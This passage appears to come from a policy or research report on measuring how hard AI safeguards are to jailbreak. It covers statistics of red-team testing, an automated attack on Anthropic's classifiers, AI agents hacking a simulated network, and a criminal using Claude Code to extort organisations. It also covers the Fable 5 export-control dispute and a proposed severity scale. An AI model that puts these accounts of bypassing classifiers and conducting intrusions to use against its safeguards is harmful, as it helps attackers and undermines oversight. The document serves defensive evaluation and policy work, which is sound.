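If a search finds no successful attack, nobody knows how much longer it would have had to run to find one. The statistical rule of three gives a limit on the success rate. After n independent failures, testers can be 95% confident that the chance of success per try is below about 3/n. If 1,000 random attacks all fail, as many as three in every 1,000 might still work. At that rate, an attacker would need 333 tries on average, but would have a 9% chance of succeeding within 33.

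Timm and colleagues used this rule to get their lower limit of $14,200. Their table gives the same figure wherever the search failed, including for Grok 4.5 in biology, so it reflects the size of the search and not the strength of a particular model. Breaking Claude Fable 5 this way might cost $15,000 or $15 million. The limit also applies to the average cost, although Timm and colleagues describe it as the least an attacker would have to spend.

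The limit applies only to attacks like the ones Timm and colleagues tried. According to Penligent, a security vendor, OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 states that the UK institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI says it dealt with the attacks the institute reported, so Timm and colleagues may have faced a stronger system than the institute did. But the institute expected further testing to uncover similar attacks, which suggests that a skilled team could break the model with much less effort than a random search would take.

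A search can also appear to fail because the grader missed a success. Timm and colleagues compared their automated grading with human judgements and found that it missed about 24% of real successes overall and 33% in biology. If the grader missed a third of every attack's successes, an attack that worked on every biology request would score 67%, below the 75% needed to count as universal.

This may partly explain why the random search found no universal jailbreaks for biology, even in the two weaker models. It can't be the whole explanation, because the expert's attacks on an earlier version of Grok produced ten. The grader presumably misses fewer successes for some attacks than for others.

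Developers who report average effort can at least include the time spent on failed searches. Suppose five testers have 40 hours each. Three succeed, after 5, 10 and 30 hours, and two run out of time. The successful testers take 15 hours on average, but all five together spend 125 hours, or about 42 hours per success.

*Helpful to a Fault* (2026) measures attacker effort with a survival curve, which shows the chance that a tester has still found no jailbreak after each number of strategies. A search that never succeeds stays in the calculation until the tester stops. The paper also calculates the area under the opposite curve, which shows the chance that the tester has found a jailbreak by each point. This area is larger when jailbreaks are found earlier, so it can differ between two models that testers eventually break equally often but at different speeds.

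### Skill and the choice of method

The same model can look strong or weak depending on who attacks it. In tests by Timm and colleagues, an experienced red-teamer made half as many attempts as a random search but found 6 times as many universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 13 times as many for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Those results come from a single expert, so they don't show how much experts differ. The expert also had to spread the attempts evenly across 23 basic strategies and didn't tailor them to any one model. Someone free to concentrate on the best strategy for one model would probably have done better.

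Measured effort also depends on the method of attack. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) revived the idea of a work factor for language models, measuring effort by the number of arithmetic operations an attack needs. It tested ten small models with three methods and up to ten queries per request. For one model with 7 billion weights, a method that requires access to the weights needed about 400 trillion operations per request to reach a 50% success rate, while a method based on ready-made prompts needed 23 trillion. An attacker can choose the method that needs fewer operations, so only the lower figure is a useful estimate of the model's work factor.

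The larger model took 20 times as many operations to break with the compute-heavy method as a model of the same family with half a billion weights. But it has 14 times as many weights, so each step of the attack takes about 14 times as much computing. Most of the apparent gain in security therefore comes from the extra computing needed to run a bigger model. On a commercial service, the developer runs the model and the attacker pays a fee per query.

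Ehghaghi and colleagues also found that within a single model, some kinds of harmful request took up to five times as much computing as others. The average over all requests can therefore be high even when the most dangerous ones take little computing. If an attacker wants only one kind of help, the developer needs the figure for that kind.

### Trying again

The number of tries a test allows can also distort comparisons between models. Ehghaghi and colleagues give the example of one model that complies with a harmful request immediately and another that refuses nine times before complying. Both have a 100% failure rate after ten tries, although the second takes ten times as many queries to break.

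In autumn 2026, OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model refused 91.5% of requests in cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If an attacker could repeat a request and each try had an independent 8.5% chance of success, at least one of ten tries would succeed against Astra 59% of the time. Against the older model, with a 41% chance per try, at least one would succeed more than 99% of the time. Astra would still be better, but by much less than on a single try.

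Tries are rarely independent, though. An 8.5% success rate could also mean that 8.5% of requests always get through and the rest never do, in which case retrying doesn't help the attacker. Evidence from repeated runs points to a mixture. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) reports running each attack prompt ten times and scoring the answers. Most prompts got the same score every time, but nearly one in five got scores ranging from the lowest possible to the highest.

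Repeating an attack can therefore help a lot at first and less later, once the requests that sometimes work have already succeeded. In the UK AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, an automated attack on Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers produced answers to a set of harmful questions that scored 25.5% on average. Taking the best of 50 answers to each question raised the score to 39.9%. A developer who assumed the 50 tries were independent would have expected a much larger increase. Finding out how fast the gains shrink requires repeating the same attacks and publishing the results for each number of tries.

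### Attackers with more time than the testers

Attackers may spend longer than any test lasts, so developers want to extrapolate the results beyond the hours tested. Clymer and colleagues extrapolate their red team's evasion curves to estimate how long a novice would need.

The simplest way is to assume that testers find jailbreaks at a constant average rate λ. The chance of success after t hours is then 1 − e^(−λt). If a red team has searched for T hours and found nothing, the rule of three puts λ below 3/T with 95% confidence, and the attacker's chance of success is at most

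1 − e^(−3t/T)

The table shows what conclusions different amounts of unsuccessful searching can support. The second row covers the red teaming of Anthropic's newest classifiers, in which nobody found a universal jailbreak.

| Hours of searching without success | Attack time with at most a 10% chance | Attack time with at most a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.5 hours | 23 hours |
| 1,736 | 61 hours | 400 hours |
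| 10,000 | 350 hours | 2,300 hours |
| 210,000 | 7,400 hours | 49,000 hours |

So 1,736 hours of testing is enough to show that an equally skilled attacker who spends a week and a half has at most a 10% chance of success, but it shows nothing useful about the 7,400-hour attacker in the earlier worked example, who has a return period of 100 years. To show that this attacker also has at most a 10% chance, a developer would need about 210,000 hours of testing, or more than 100 people working full-time for a year. A test of ordinary length can't distinguish a safeguard that would hold against this attacker from one that would almost certainly fail.

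These limits also assume a constant rate. The rate may instead fall as attackers run out of ideas, or rise as they learn from their failures. A hundred people who work for 17 hours each spend about as much time as the testers did, but none of them gets as far into the problem as one person who works on it for 1,700 hours.

*Boundary Point Jailbreaking* describes an automated attack that shows how suddenly the rate of successful attacks can change. According to the UK AI Security Institute, human red teamers had spent more than 3,700 hours attacking Anthropic's classifiers and had fully succeeded only once. Anthropic also reports one universal jailbreak from its bounty for the first generation of classifiers. A developer who fitted a curve to those hours would have expected the next success to take thousands more hours. The institute's automated search then found a universal jailbreak using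 about 660,000 queries, at a cost of about $330.

That price leaves out most of the effort. The institute spent months developing the method, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it even with help. Inventing the attack may well have taken about as much work as the earlier 3,700 hours, though an attacker who already has the method doesn't have to repeat that work.

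The institute's accounts were also exempt from bans. Anyone else who sent so many suspicious queries would probably lose their account, and if each account lasted 1,000 queries, the search would need 660 accounts. Getting that many past identity checks might cost far more than $330. A test that leaves out bans measures the classifier's strength, but someone still has to estimate the cost of evading the other safeguards.

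A developer can reasonably use measured effort to judge attackers who resemble its testers and have a small fraction of the testers' total time. Many of the people who might misuse a public chatbot fit this description. For attackers with thousands of hours, the effort curve depends almost entirely on how quickly they are assumed to make discoveries, and the test provides little evidence about that rate.

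### Making results comparable

Results from different laboratories are hard to compare partly because the laboratories define success differently. In July 2026, *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Cisco researchers had got past the safeguards of major chatbots within five turns of conversation, with success rates of up to 88%. The same month, Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak for two leading models. Both findings can be right, because a tester can get one harmful answer without having a method that works on most requests.

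| Test | What counts as a success |
|---|---|
| Cisco | Biological weapons information within five turns |
| Timm and colleagues | One attack that works on at least 75% of 72 requests in a field |
| Cunningham and colleagues | One attack that answers all eight questions in at least half the detail of an unguarded model |
| OpenAI's biology bounty | One prompt that gets answers to five questions in a new chat without setting off moderation |

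A shared benchmark removes some of these differences. MLCommons, an industry group, applies widely known jailbreaks to each system and measures how much less often the system gives safe answers under attack. It uses the same graders for every system and sorts the results into five grades. This makes the scores comparable, but developers can prepare for public attacks, so the grades don't measure how much work a new attack would take.

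To make measurements of effort comparable, a developer would have to publish a full curve showing the share of testers who had succeeded after each number of hours or queries. The curve should include testers who failed and show when they stopped. The developer should also describe the assumed attacker, as Palia and colleagues advise, and say whether the testers faced bans. Finally, the developer should report the effort needed to invent an attack separately from the effort needed to reuse it, as evaluators do when they score smart cards.

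Even then, one team may do in seven hours what takes another 20. Laboratories could deal with this by having every team also attack the same reference model, whose safeguards never change. If one team takes two hours to break the reference model and another takes six, readers could roughly convert between their results. The conversion would work best for attacks similar to those that beat the reference model. The laboratories would also have to keep the reference model's weaknesses secret so that later teams couldn't look them up.

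## How fast the assumed attacker goes out of date

A measurement of how much effort an attack takes holds only for the tools attackers had at the time. If a novice gets a program that can do an expert's work, a safeguard that would have taken the novice a year to beat may take a week. AI models are becoming such programs, at least for breaking into computers.

### The scarcity of skilled attackers

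*Offense at Scale*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking abilities, argues that most defences have relied on "attacker scarcity". Sophisticated intrusions take rare experts a lot of time, and those experts go after the most valuable targets. A software company with 50 employees is fairly safe from them because they are busy elsewhere, not because its defences are good. Large companies benefit too, since they can plan for a limited number of serious attempts.

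AI can change this without running a whole attack. A few steps in an intrusion have always needed a specialist, and if a model does those steps, the attacker no longer has to find or pay one. Suppose an intrusion takes $50,000 of specialists' time and succeeds half the time. The attacker profits only if victims of successful intrusions pay more than $100,000 on average. If $500 of computing does the same work, the break-even payment falls to $1,000, and the small company becomes worth attacking. In Clymer and colleagues' formula, cheap expertise then raises both the number of attempts and the chance that each succeeds.

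Irregular's original evidence was thin. It described one hard cryptography task, of a kind that had until recently been at the limit of models' abilities, and gave no success rates. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives success rates for attacks on real, current software with no planted weaknesses. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded at 14% of the easy tasks and 15% of the medium ones, while its successor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded at 63% and 30%.

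### What criminals have done with AI

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a criminal who used the company's coding agent, Claude Code, against at least 17 organisations in about a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. The criminal stole data and demanded between $75,000 and $500,000 to keep it private. Claude did much of the intrusion work, chose which data to take and calculated how much to demand. Anthropic concluded that one person with AI can have the impact of a criminal team.

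This case is better evidence about scale than about skill, because Anthropic calls the criminal sophisticated and the criminal gave Claude written instructions on which methods to use. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) includes a clearer example of a low-skilled attacker. This attacker sold ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until they pay) for $400 to $1,200 a package, but apparently couldn't have written or repaired its core parts without Claude.

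The same article describes North Korean workers who couldn't write basic code unaided but used Claude to get and keep programming jobs at large American technology companies. They wanted the salaries, but a similar worker at an AI developer would also have an insider's access, which is hard for an outside thief to get.

Anthropic later studied 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse. *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* reports that the least skilled users employed about 16 distinct techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. Using many techniques was once a sign of expertise but is now only weak evidence of it. The accounts may not be typical, because Anthropic included only those it knew enough about, and the counts don't show how many techniques worked. Still, a developer that judges skill by counting the techniques in its logs will probably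 mistake some novices for experts.

Attacks have also become faster. CyberScoop cites a case from Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) in which criminals stole more than 2,100 credentials across more than 40 companies' cloud accounts in about 34 hours. AI agents did nearly all the work. A profile that gives an attacker "several weeks" therefore describes a much more dangerous attacker than it did a few years ago.

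### A hardened network for $168

In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published results from Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network. AISI spent five months building it with a security firm, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. Unlike earlier simulations, Zero Energy contained no deliberate weak route for models to find.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models broke into the network in every completed run without human help. The times and costs come from AISI's technical report, as quoted in Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

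| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). An amateur in RAND's lowest tier, with $1,000 and several days, could afford five runs at the median price. But AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, which the amateur would first need to get past.

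Eight months earlier, Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete an easier AISI simulation, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. The simulated network was small and weakly defended. The model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, and a later version in 6 of 10, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. AISI's chief executive had expected Zero Energy to go unbeaten for much longer than it did.

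However, Zero Energy's computers had only automated protection, and no person or AI system responded to alerts. The attacker's speed would matter if defenders were present. A team that always stopped intruders after 24 hours would have interrupted at least half of GPT-6 Astra's runs, but at most half of GPT-6.2 Astra's.

The network was also small, with no real users and none of the cloud services that most organisations rely on. It lacked recent software updates, and AISI had turned off one Windows protection for technical reasons. A configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. This may have made the network easier for all of them, but it doesn't explain the difference between them, since GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same advantage and still failed. But AISI thinks a bigger budget or a human guiding the model could improve the results.

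### How long a capability stays out of reach

An attacker who can't get past a commercial model's safeguards can wait for a similarly capable open-weight model, whose developer publishes the weights. The wait is currently about half a year. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found in July 2026 that the leading open-weight models performed like closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. For open-weight models released between January and September 2025, the gap was 6 to 10 months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap at 6 to 7 months in October 2026, and The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports Lyptus Research's estimate of 5.7 months. These groups used different tests, so the October figure doesn't show that the gap has widened since July.

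OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November 2026. If open-weight models stay 4 to 7 months behind, one will match Astra's hacking ability between mid-March and mid-June 2027. It could take longer, since AISI warns that its results don't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jump closed models made in April 2026. Some attackers could get the capability much sooner by jailbreaking Astra or stealing its weights.

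Open-weight models also tend to be cheaper. AISI estimated that a long run on one of its simulated networks cost $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and about $85 with comparable closed models. Epoch AI found that a later version, GLM 5.3, could produce working attacks on six releases of Firefox for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes.

Uren (2026) argued in a newsletter on Lawfare that governments can no longer keep these capabilities out of malicious hands because open-weight models are so close behind. A single developer has even less control, since a thief can attack its network with another company's model, however good the developer's own safeguards are. Its tests should therefore assume an attacker who has at least the best open-weight model available.

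### What AI doesn't supply

By the autumn of 2026, officials had not seen the rapid rise in successful attacks that would be expected if a lack of skill were the only thing holding attackers back (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). In November the NCSC's head warned of a "real prospect" of an unprecedented increase in attacks in the coming months, but experts had still not seen exploitation rise to match the number of weaknesses that software companies were finding (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months*).

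Attackers may be slow to adopt new tools, or record numbers of software fixes may be holding them off. Attacks may also always have been limited by more than skill, since an extortionist still has to negotiate with victims, collect the money and avoid arrest. The evidence that models can do expert work is therefore much stronger than the evidence about how many more attacks will follow.

The gap between a model's ability and an attacker's is wider in biology than in computer intrusion. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind leading closed models on biology tasks too, and refused none of the sensitive ones it received. But a model doesn't provide materials, equipment or practical laboratory experience. It can do far more of a computer intrusion, which takes place almost entirely on computers.

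Of Zhang's six attributes, AI mainly adds technical sophistication and domain knowledge, and it saves time. It doesn't give a criminal a laboratory, or the legal protection and decades of accumulated access that RAND says the most capable states have. A developer should therefore update each attribute separately. Moving every attacker up a tier would overstate the danger from a novice in biology and might understate the danger from a novice in hacking.

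### Design loads in a changing climate

Structural engineers have a slower version of the same problem. In *Climate Change, Codes, and the Structural Engineer's Standard of Care* (Castillo, 2026), an adviser on professional liability points out that even the newest building codes rest on historical data, often from the middle and late twentieth century. If storms are getting stronger, a wind with a 700-year return period in the old records now comes more often than that.

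When the yearly chance of a stronger wind changes, the chance of at least one in n years becomes

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

where p₁ is the chance in the first year, p₂ the chance in the second, and so on. If the yearly chance starts at 1 in 700 and grows by 1% a year, the 50-year chance is about 9%, compared with 7% if it stays constant.

Engineers can respond by using projected loads, which come from climate models instead of old records. Castillo recommends these projections as a screening tool, not as design requirements, because climate models measure different aspects of risk and their results differ. An engineer would compare two or three sources, take a closer look at any hazard that seems to be growing, and record the assumptions and the client's decision.

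A standards committee can also revise its maps more often. ASCE 7 comes out about every six years, which is frequent enough to track a slow trend, but a new edition doesn't strengthen existing buildings, so engineers have to include a margin in the original design. In the example, designing for today's 900-year wind would bring the 50-year chance back to about 7%. By Peterka and Shahid's formula, that would raise the design force by only about 4%.

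### How often to review the assumed attacker

The Decoder reports that Lyptus Research measured hacking ability by how long a task would take a human. On this measure, the ability of the best models has doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024. If ability doubles every d months, it grows by a factor of 2^(t/d) in t months.

| Time between reviews | Growth at 9.8 months per doubling | Growth at 5.7 months per doubling |
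|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.2 times | 1.4 times |
| 6 months | 1.5 times | 2.1 times |
| 1 year | 2.3 times | 4.3 times |
| 3 years, the longest gap between mock attacks on American nuclear plants | 13 times | 80 times |
| 6 years, roughly the gap between editions of ASCE 7 | 160 times | 6,300 times |

A developer can use the same formula to set a review date. Suppose its safeguards passed a test against an attacker m times as capable as today's, and that the next round of testing and repairs will take r months. The developer has to begin that round after

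d × log₂ m − r

months. With a doubling time of 5.7 months, a margin of four and three months for testing and repairs, it should start after about eight months. With a margin of two, it should start after less than three. A margin below 1.4 would run out before the repairs were finished.

Irregular criticises companies for auditing their security policies only once a quarter. The growth in attackers' capability alone doesn't support this criticism, because a company with a margin of 1.5 is still ahead of attackers after three months. Irregular's better argument is that employees keep changing a company's systems, so its protections can weaken between audits even if attackers stay the same.

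These calculations roughly approximate a doubling in attacker capability as a doubling in task length. Measured task length also depends on how much computing the tester allows. GPT-5.3 Codex managed 3.1-hour tasks with two million tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes) and 10.5-hour tasks with ten million. At the recent pace, models would need about ten months of progress to improve that much on the same budget. A developer that wants to track attacker capability over time should therefore keep the computing budget fixed or report results for several budgets.

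A review is even more urgent for a developer that chooses its assumed attacker by probability. In the earlier worked example with an exponent of −1.5, a safeguard that takes 7,400 hours to beat fails once a century. If AI makes each hour of an attacker's work k times as productive and the number of attempts stays the same, successes become k^1.5 times as frequent. If k doubles every 5.7 months, then after one year the safeguard fails about once every 11 years, and after two years it fails about once every 15 months.

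To keep the expected number of successes in the first year at 0.01, the safeguard would have to start about 2.4 times as strong, at roughly 17,000 hours. The engineer in the wind example had to design for 4% more force to cover 50 years.

Using a margin to protect a classifier for long therefore takes a lot of resources. Frequent review is better, because a developer can retrain a classifier in weeks. Buildings and specialised chips can't be changed that quickly. If a data centre takes two years to build, attackers may be 5 to 18 times as capable by the time it opens, so its designers need large margins or protections that don't depend on the attacker's skill, such as the limit on outgoing data in the draft SL5 standard.

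Projections are useful over short periods. An AI developer can give its red team today's best closed model with the safeguards off and see roughly what many attackers will have in about six months, whereas an engineer can't test a beam in the storms of 2070. Longer forecasts are less reliable. NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* looks ahead to 2028, and according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, the agency expects attackers to be exploiting known flaws in old technology at scale by then. That forecast can help a company decide which systems to replace, but a tester can't use it to decide how many hours to allow.

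A fixed schedule can also miss a sudden change. Lyptus' trend is fairly smooth, but on Zero Energy the success rate went from zero with GPT-5.6 Sol to 100% with GPT-6 Astra. Developers should also review their assumptions whenever a new model completes a test that earlier models failed. In response to the Zero Energy results, the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) urged organisations to reassess their risks. This approach works only while some tests remain unsolved, and AISI needed five months to build a test that two models completed on their first attempt.

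## What a stronger assumption costs and who decides

Each time a developer reviews how strong an attacker to assume, it will probably have to assume a stronger one. Safeguards that stop stronger attackers usually block more legitimate work too, so someone has to decide how much legitimate work to give up for more protection. In June 2026, Anthropic and the US government reached opposite conclusions about this trade-off for Claude Fable 5.

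### Why Anthropic took Fable 5 offline

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. It also released Mythos 5, a version of the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a few trusted partners. On 12 June the Commerce Department placed both under export controls, which barred foreign nationals from using them even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. According to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), by the Washington think tank CNAS, the government had never before used these powers to restrict an AI model.

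Officials had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case the model also wrote code to show how a vulnerability could be exploited. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes this as a minor bypass that gave access only to routine defensive work. Less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities when Anthropic gave them the same tasks. Every model Anthropic tested could write the same exploit code, including Claude Haiku 4.5, which is from its smallest line of models.

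The administration took the report more seriously and described its source as a "highly credible trusted partner", according to CNAS. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, said the White House had asked Anthropic's chief executive to fix or withdraw Fable 5, and that the chief executive had declined. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) reports Sacks's account and Anthropic's response that the government's standard would "essentially halt all new model deployments" by leading companies.

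The UK AI Security Institute had meanwhile got further than Amazon, going by Anthropic's description of Amazon's bypass. Xander Davies, who leads the institute's red team, wrote on 9 June that his team had developed a jailbreak in only a few hours that got malicious answers to single questions. After two more days of work, it sometimes also let the model carry out several steps of a malicious task using software tools. Davies called this substantial progress towards a universal jailbreak. It isn't clear whether the result influenced the export controls, which both Anthropic and the Wall Street Journal traced to Amazon's report.

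The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a new classifier to block Amazon's method. Users got Fable 5 back the next day.

### The attacker each side had in mind

Neither side published a description of the attacker it was worried about, but their arguments imply different ones. Anthropic's argument assumes an attacker who can already use the other models on the market, so a bypass is dangerous only if it unlocks something those models can't do. The administration seems to have assumed someone who could reproduce Amazon's method and take it further, perhaps a foreign government, since the order singled out foreign nationals. The institute's testers showed what specialists could do in a few days.

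Anthropic's comparison is good evidence that Amazon's examples were harmless, but weaker evidence that the bypass was. If less capable models could find all the vulnerabilities in the report, those vulnerabilities were too easy to show whether the bypass also unlocked abilities that only Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have. A tester could find out by using the bypass on tasks that other models fail. Anthropic states that the bypass exposed no such ability, but doesn't describe such a test.

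The institute's work gives the administration's assumption some support, because its testers extended a jailbreak for single questions into one that sometimes worked for longer tasks. But those testers were among the best in the world at jailbreaking models, and Anthropic reported three weeks later that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. Anthropic also had a point that if a government withdraws a model whenever experts find any way past its safeguards, it will have to withdraw nearly every model. A strict worst-case test is useless for comparing products for the same reason.

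### The price of a safety margin

In a post published after Fable 5's return, Anthropic divides the requests its cyber classifiers handle into four kinds: prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware; high-risk work that both attackers and defenders do, such as developing exploits; low-risk work that both do, such as scanning public systems; and benign work, such as debugging. Fable 5's classifiers aim to block the first two kinds, but they also block a large fraction of the third and, by mistake, some of the fourth.

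Anthropic calls these extra blocks a safety margin. A classifier blocks requests that look unsafe, so an attacker will try to disguise a harmful request as a safe one. If the developer also blocks requests that are probably harmless, the attacker needs a better disguise. A weak jailbreak may then get some requests in this margin past the classifier without reaching anything dangerous, which is what Anthropic thinks happened with Amazon's method.

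For Fable 5, Anthropic made the margin much wider than in any earlier launch and expected users to find the extra refusals frustrating. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* gives a first-hand example of the margin's effect, in which a classifier passed a request for research on jailbreaks from Fable 5 to the weaker Opus 4.8. This fallback makes a false alarm less disruptive, because the user still gets an answer.

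The new classifier in the June repair blocked more than 99% of attempts to use the method in Amazon's report, but it also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic didn't publish how many more.

Even a small false-alarm rate can matter because harmful requests are rare. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor in which Claude assesses each conversation after responding. On Fable 5, it flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, with a false-positive rate of 1%. The monitor flags conversations for review and doesn't block them, but the same figures can illustrate how often blocking at that accuracy would stop harmless conversations.

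Suppose that one conversation in 1,000 is harmful. If b is the harmful share, s the share of harmful conversations that the classifier catches and f its false-positive rate, then the share of blocked conversations that are really harmful is

bs / (bs + (1 − b)f)

With b at 0.1%, s at 78% and f at 1%, this comes to about 7%. The table shows the result for a million conversations, and also for a hypothetical wider margin that catches 90% of harmful conversations but blocks 3% of harmless ones.

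| Margin | Harmful, blocked | Harmful, missed | Harmless, blocked | Harmless blocked per harmful one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 780 | 220 | 9,990 | 13 |
| Wider | 900 | 100 | 29,970 | 33 |

The last column understates the downside of widening the margin. The developer stops 120 more harmful conversations by blocking 19,980 more harmless ones, or about 167 for each. If each wrongful block wastes $2 of someone's time, the wider margin is worthwhile only if stopping another harmful conversation prevents more than about $330 of damage on average. Stopping a conversation that would have helped a gang shut down a hospital prevents far more damage than that, while stopping one in which a teenager asks for a well-known trick prevents less. If only one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, the break-even figure rises to about $3,300.

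Stronger attackers do more damage when they succeed, which makes the calculation more favourable, but they are also better at disguising their requests, so a margin that catches 90% of ordinary misuse may catch a much smaller share of theirs. The 78% figure has a similar limit because Zhang and colleagues measured it against another classifier's labels, so a conversation that got past both classifiers wouldn't count as a miss.

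Tests of safeguards should therefore report both kinds of error. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index in December that combines the two. It measures how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones, so a developer can't score well just by making its model refuse more. Part of the index tests whether models still refuse harmful requests under common adversarial techniques.

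### Repair instead of strength

A developer can also accept that attackers will find jailbreaks and try to fix each one before it does much harm. The number of harmful uses before the repair is roughly

u × (d + r)

where u is the number of harmful uses per day, d is how many days pass before the developer learns of the jailbreak, and r is how many days the repair takes. Suppose attackers use a jailbreak twice a day.

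| When the developer learns of the jailbreak | Uses with a 14-day repair | Uses with a 1-day repair |
|---|---|---|
| The day attackers start using it | 28 | 2 |
| 60 days later | 148 | 122 |

The faster repair prevents 93% of the harmful uses in the first case but only 18% in the second. Quick repair therefore helps little unless the developer also finds out about the problem quickly, from its own monitoring or from outsiders. Zhang and colleagues report that their monitor has uncovered large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods missed.

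Reporting a jailbreak to an AI developer from outside is harder than it should be. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, found that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with a specific route for reporting jailbreaks. Most of their programmes require confidentiality agreements that can stop a researcher from warning other companies whose models have the same weakness. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper told the company now called SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. After the June episode, Anthropic opened a programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 that anyone can use without a confidentiality agreement, but it doesn't pay for reports.

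A repair may also fix only part of the weakness. Anthropic's figure of more than 99% applies to the specific technique in Amazon's report, and an attacker who knows about the repair will try variations. CNAS recommends that the government test variants of each reported jailbreak as well as the original. Blocking a whole family of variants usually means widening the margin, so hurried repairs can add false alarms that take longer to remove.

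Some harm happens too fast for any repair to prevent. A developer that promises to respond within a month, as in the safety case by Clymer and colleagues, can limit a weapons project that takes a novice most of a year, but not an intrusion that takes a day. GPT-6.2 Astra typically broke into the Zero Energy network in well under a day, so even a next-day repair would usually come too late. Attackers can also save a jailbreak and use it against many targets at once. A repair doesn't recover stolen data or make an attacker forget a vulnerability that the model has already found.

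When harm can happen quickly, a developer needs safeguards that stop the first attempt, or it needs to limit who can make one. Anthropic limited access to Mythos 5 by giving it only to chosen partners. CNAS lists verifying users' identity as one possible response to a serious jailbreak, stronger than a targeted repair but milder than cutting off the public. If Anthropic had had such checks in place in June, it might have been able to comply with the order without switching off the model for everyone. A shutdown is the fastest repair, but it also blocks every harmless request. British MP Tom Tugendhat complained that dozens of British hospitals and companies had lost access overnight, SiliconANGLE reports.

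### A severity scale for cyber jailbreaks

During the dispute, neither side had an agreed measure of how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic has since drafted one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (none) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

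An assessor scores a jailbreak on four criteria and adds up the scores. Capability gain is how much more the jailbreak lets an attacker do than they could with tools already available, including other AI models. Breadth is how many different targets or kinds of attack it works for. Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and AI skill an attacker who has the method needs to turn it into a working attack. Discoverability is how easily an attacker can get hold of the method. A public jailbreak gets full marks for discoverability, while one that took months of specialist work, or that only a trusted researcher knows, gets zero.

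If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. Otherwise, the total score sets a minimum level. Assessors can raise it, for example if the developer has no quick way to fix the problem, but they can't lower it.

The table shows how the scoring works in four cases. The scores and thresholds are illustrative, and the thresholds may differ from those in the draft. Each criterion is scored from 0 to 4, and a total of 1 to 4 counts as low, 5 to 8 as medium, 9 to 12 as high and 13 to 16 as critical.

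| Criterion | Amazon's bypass, if weaker models can match it | The same bypass, if it adds a little | A universal jailbreak that only its testers know | The same jailbreak after someone publishes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Breadth | – | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Ease of weaponisation | – | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Discoverability | – | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 0 | 6 | 10 | 14 |
| Level | CJS-0 | CJS-2 | CJS-3 | CJS-4 |

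In this example, one point for capability gain moves Amazon's bypass from "none" to "medium". So the scale alone wouldn't have ended the argument in June, but with it the two sides would have seen what they disagreed about and could have tested that.

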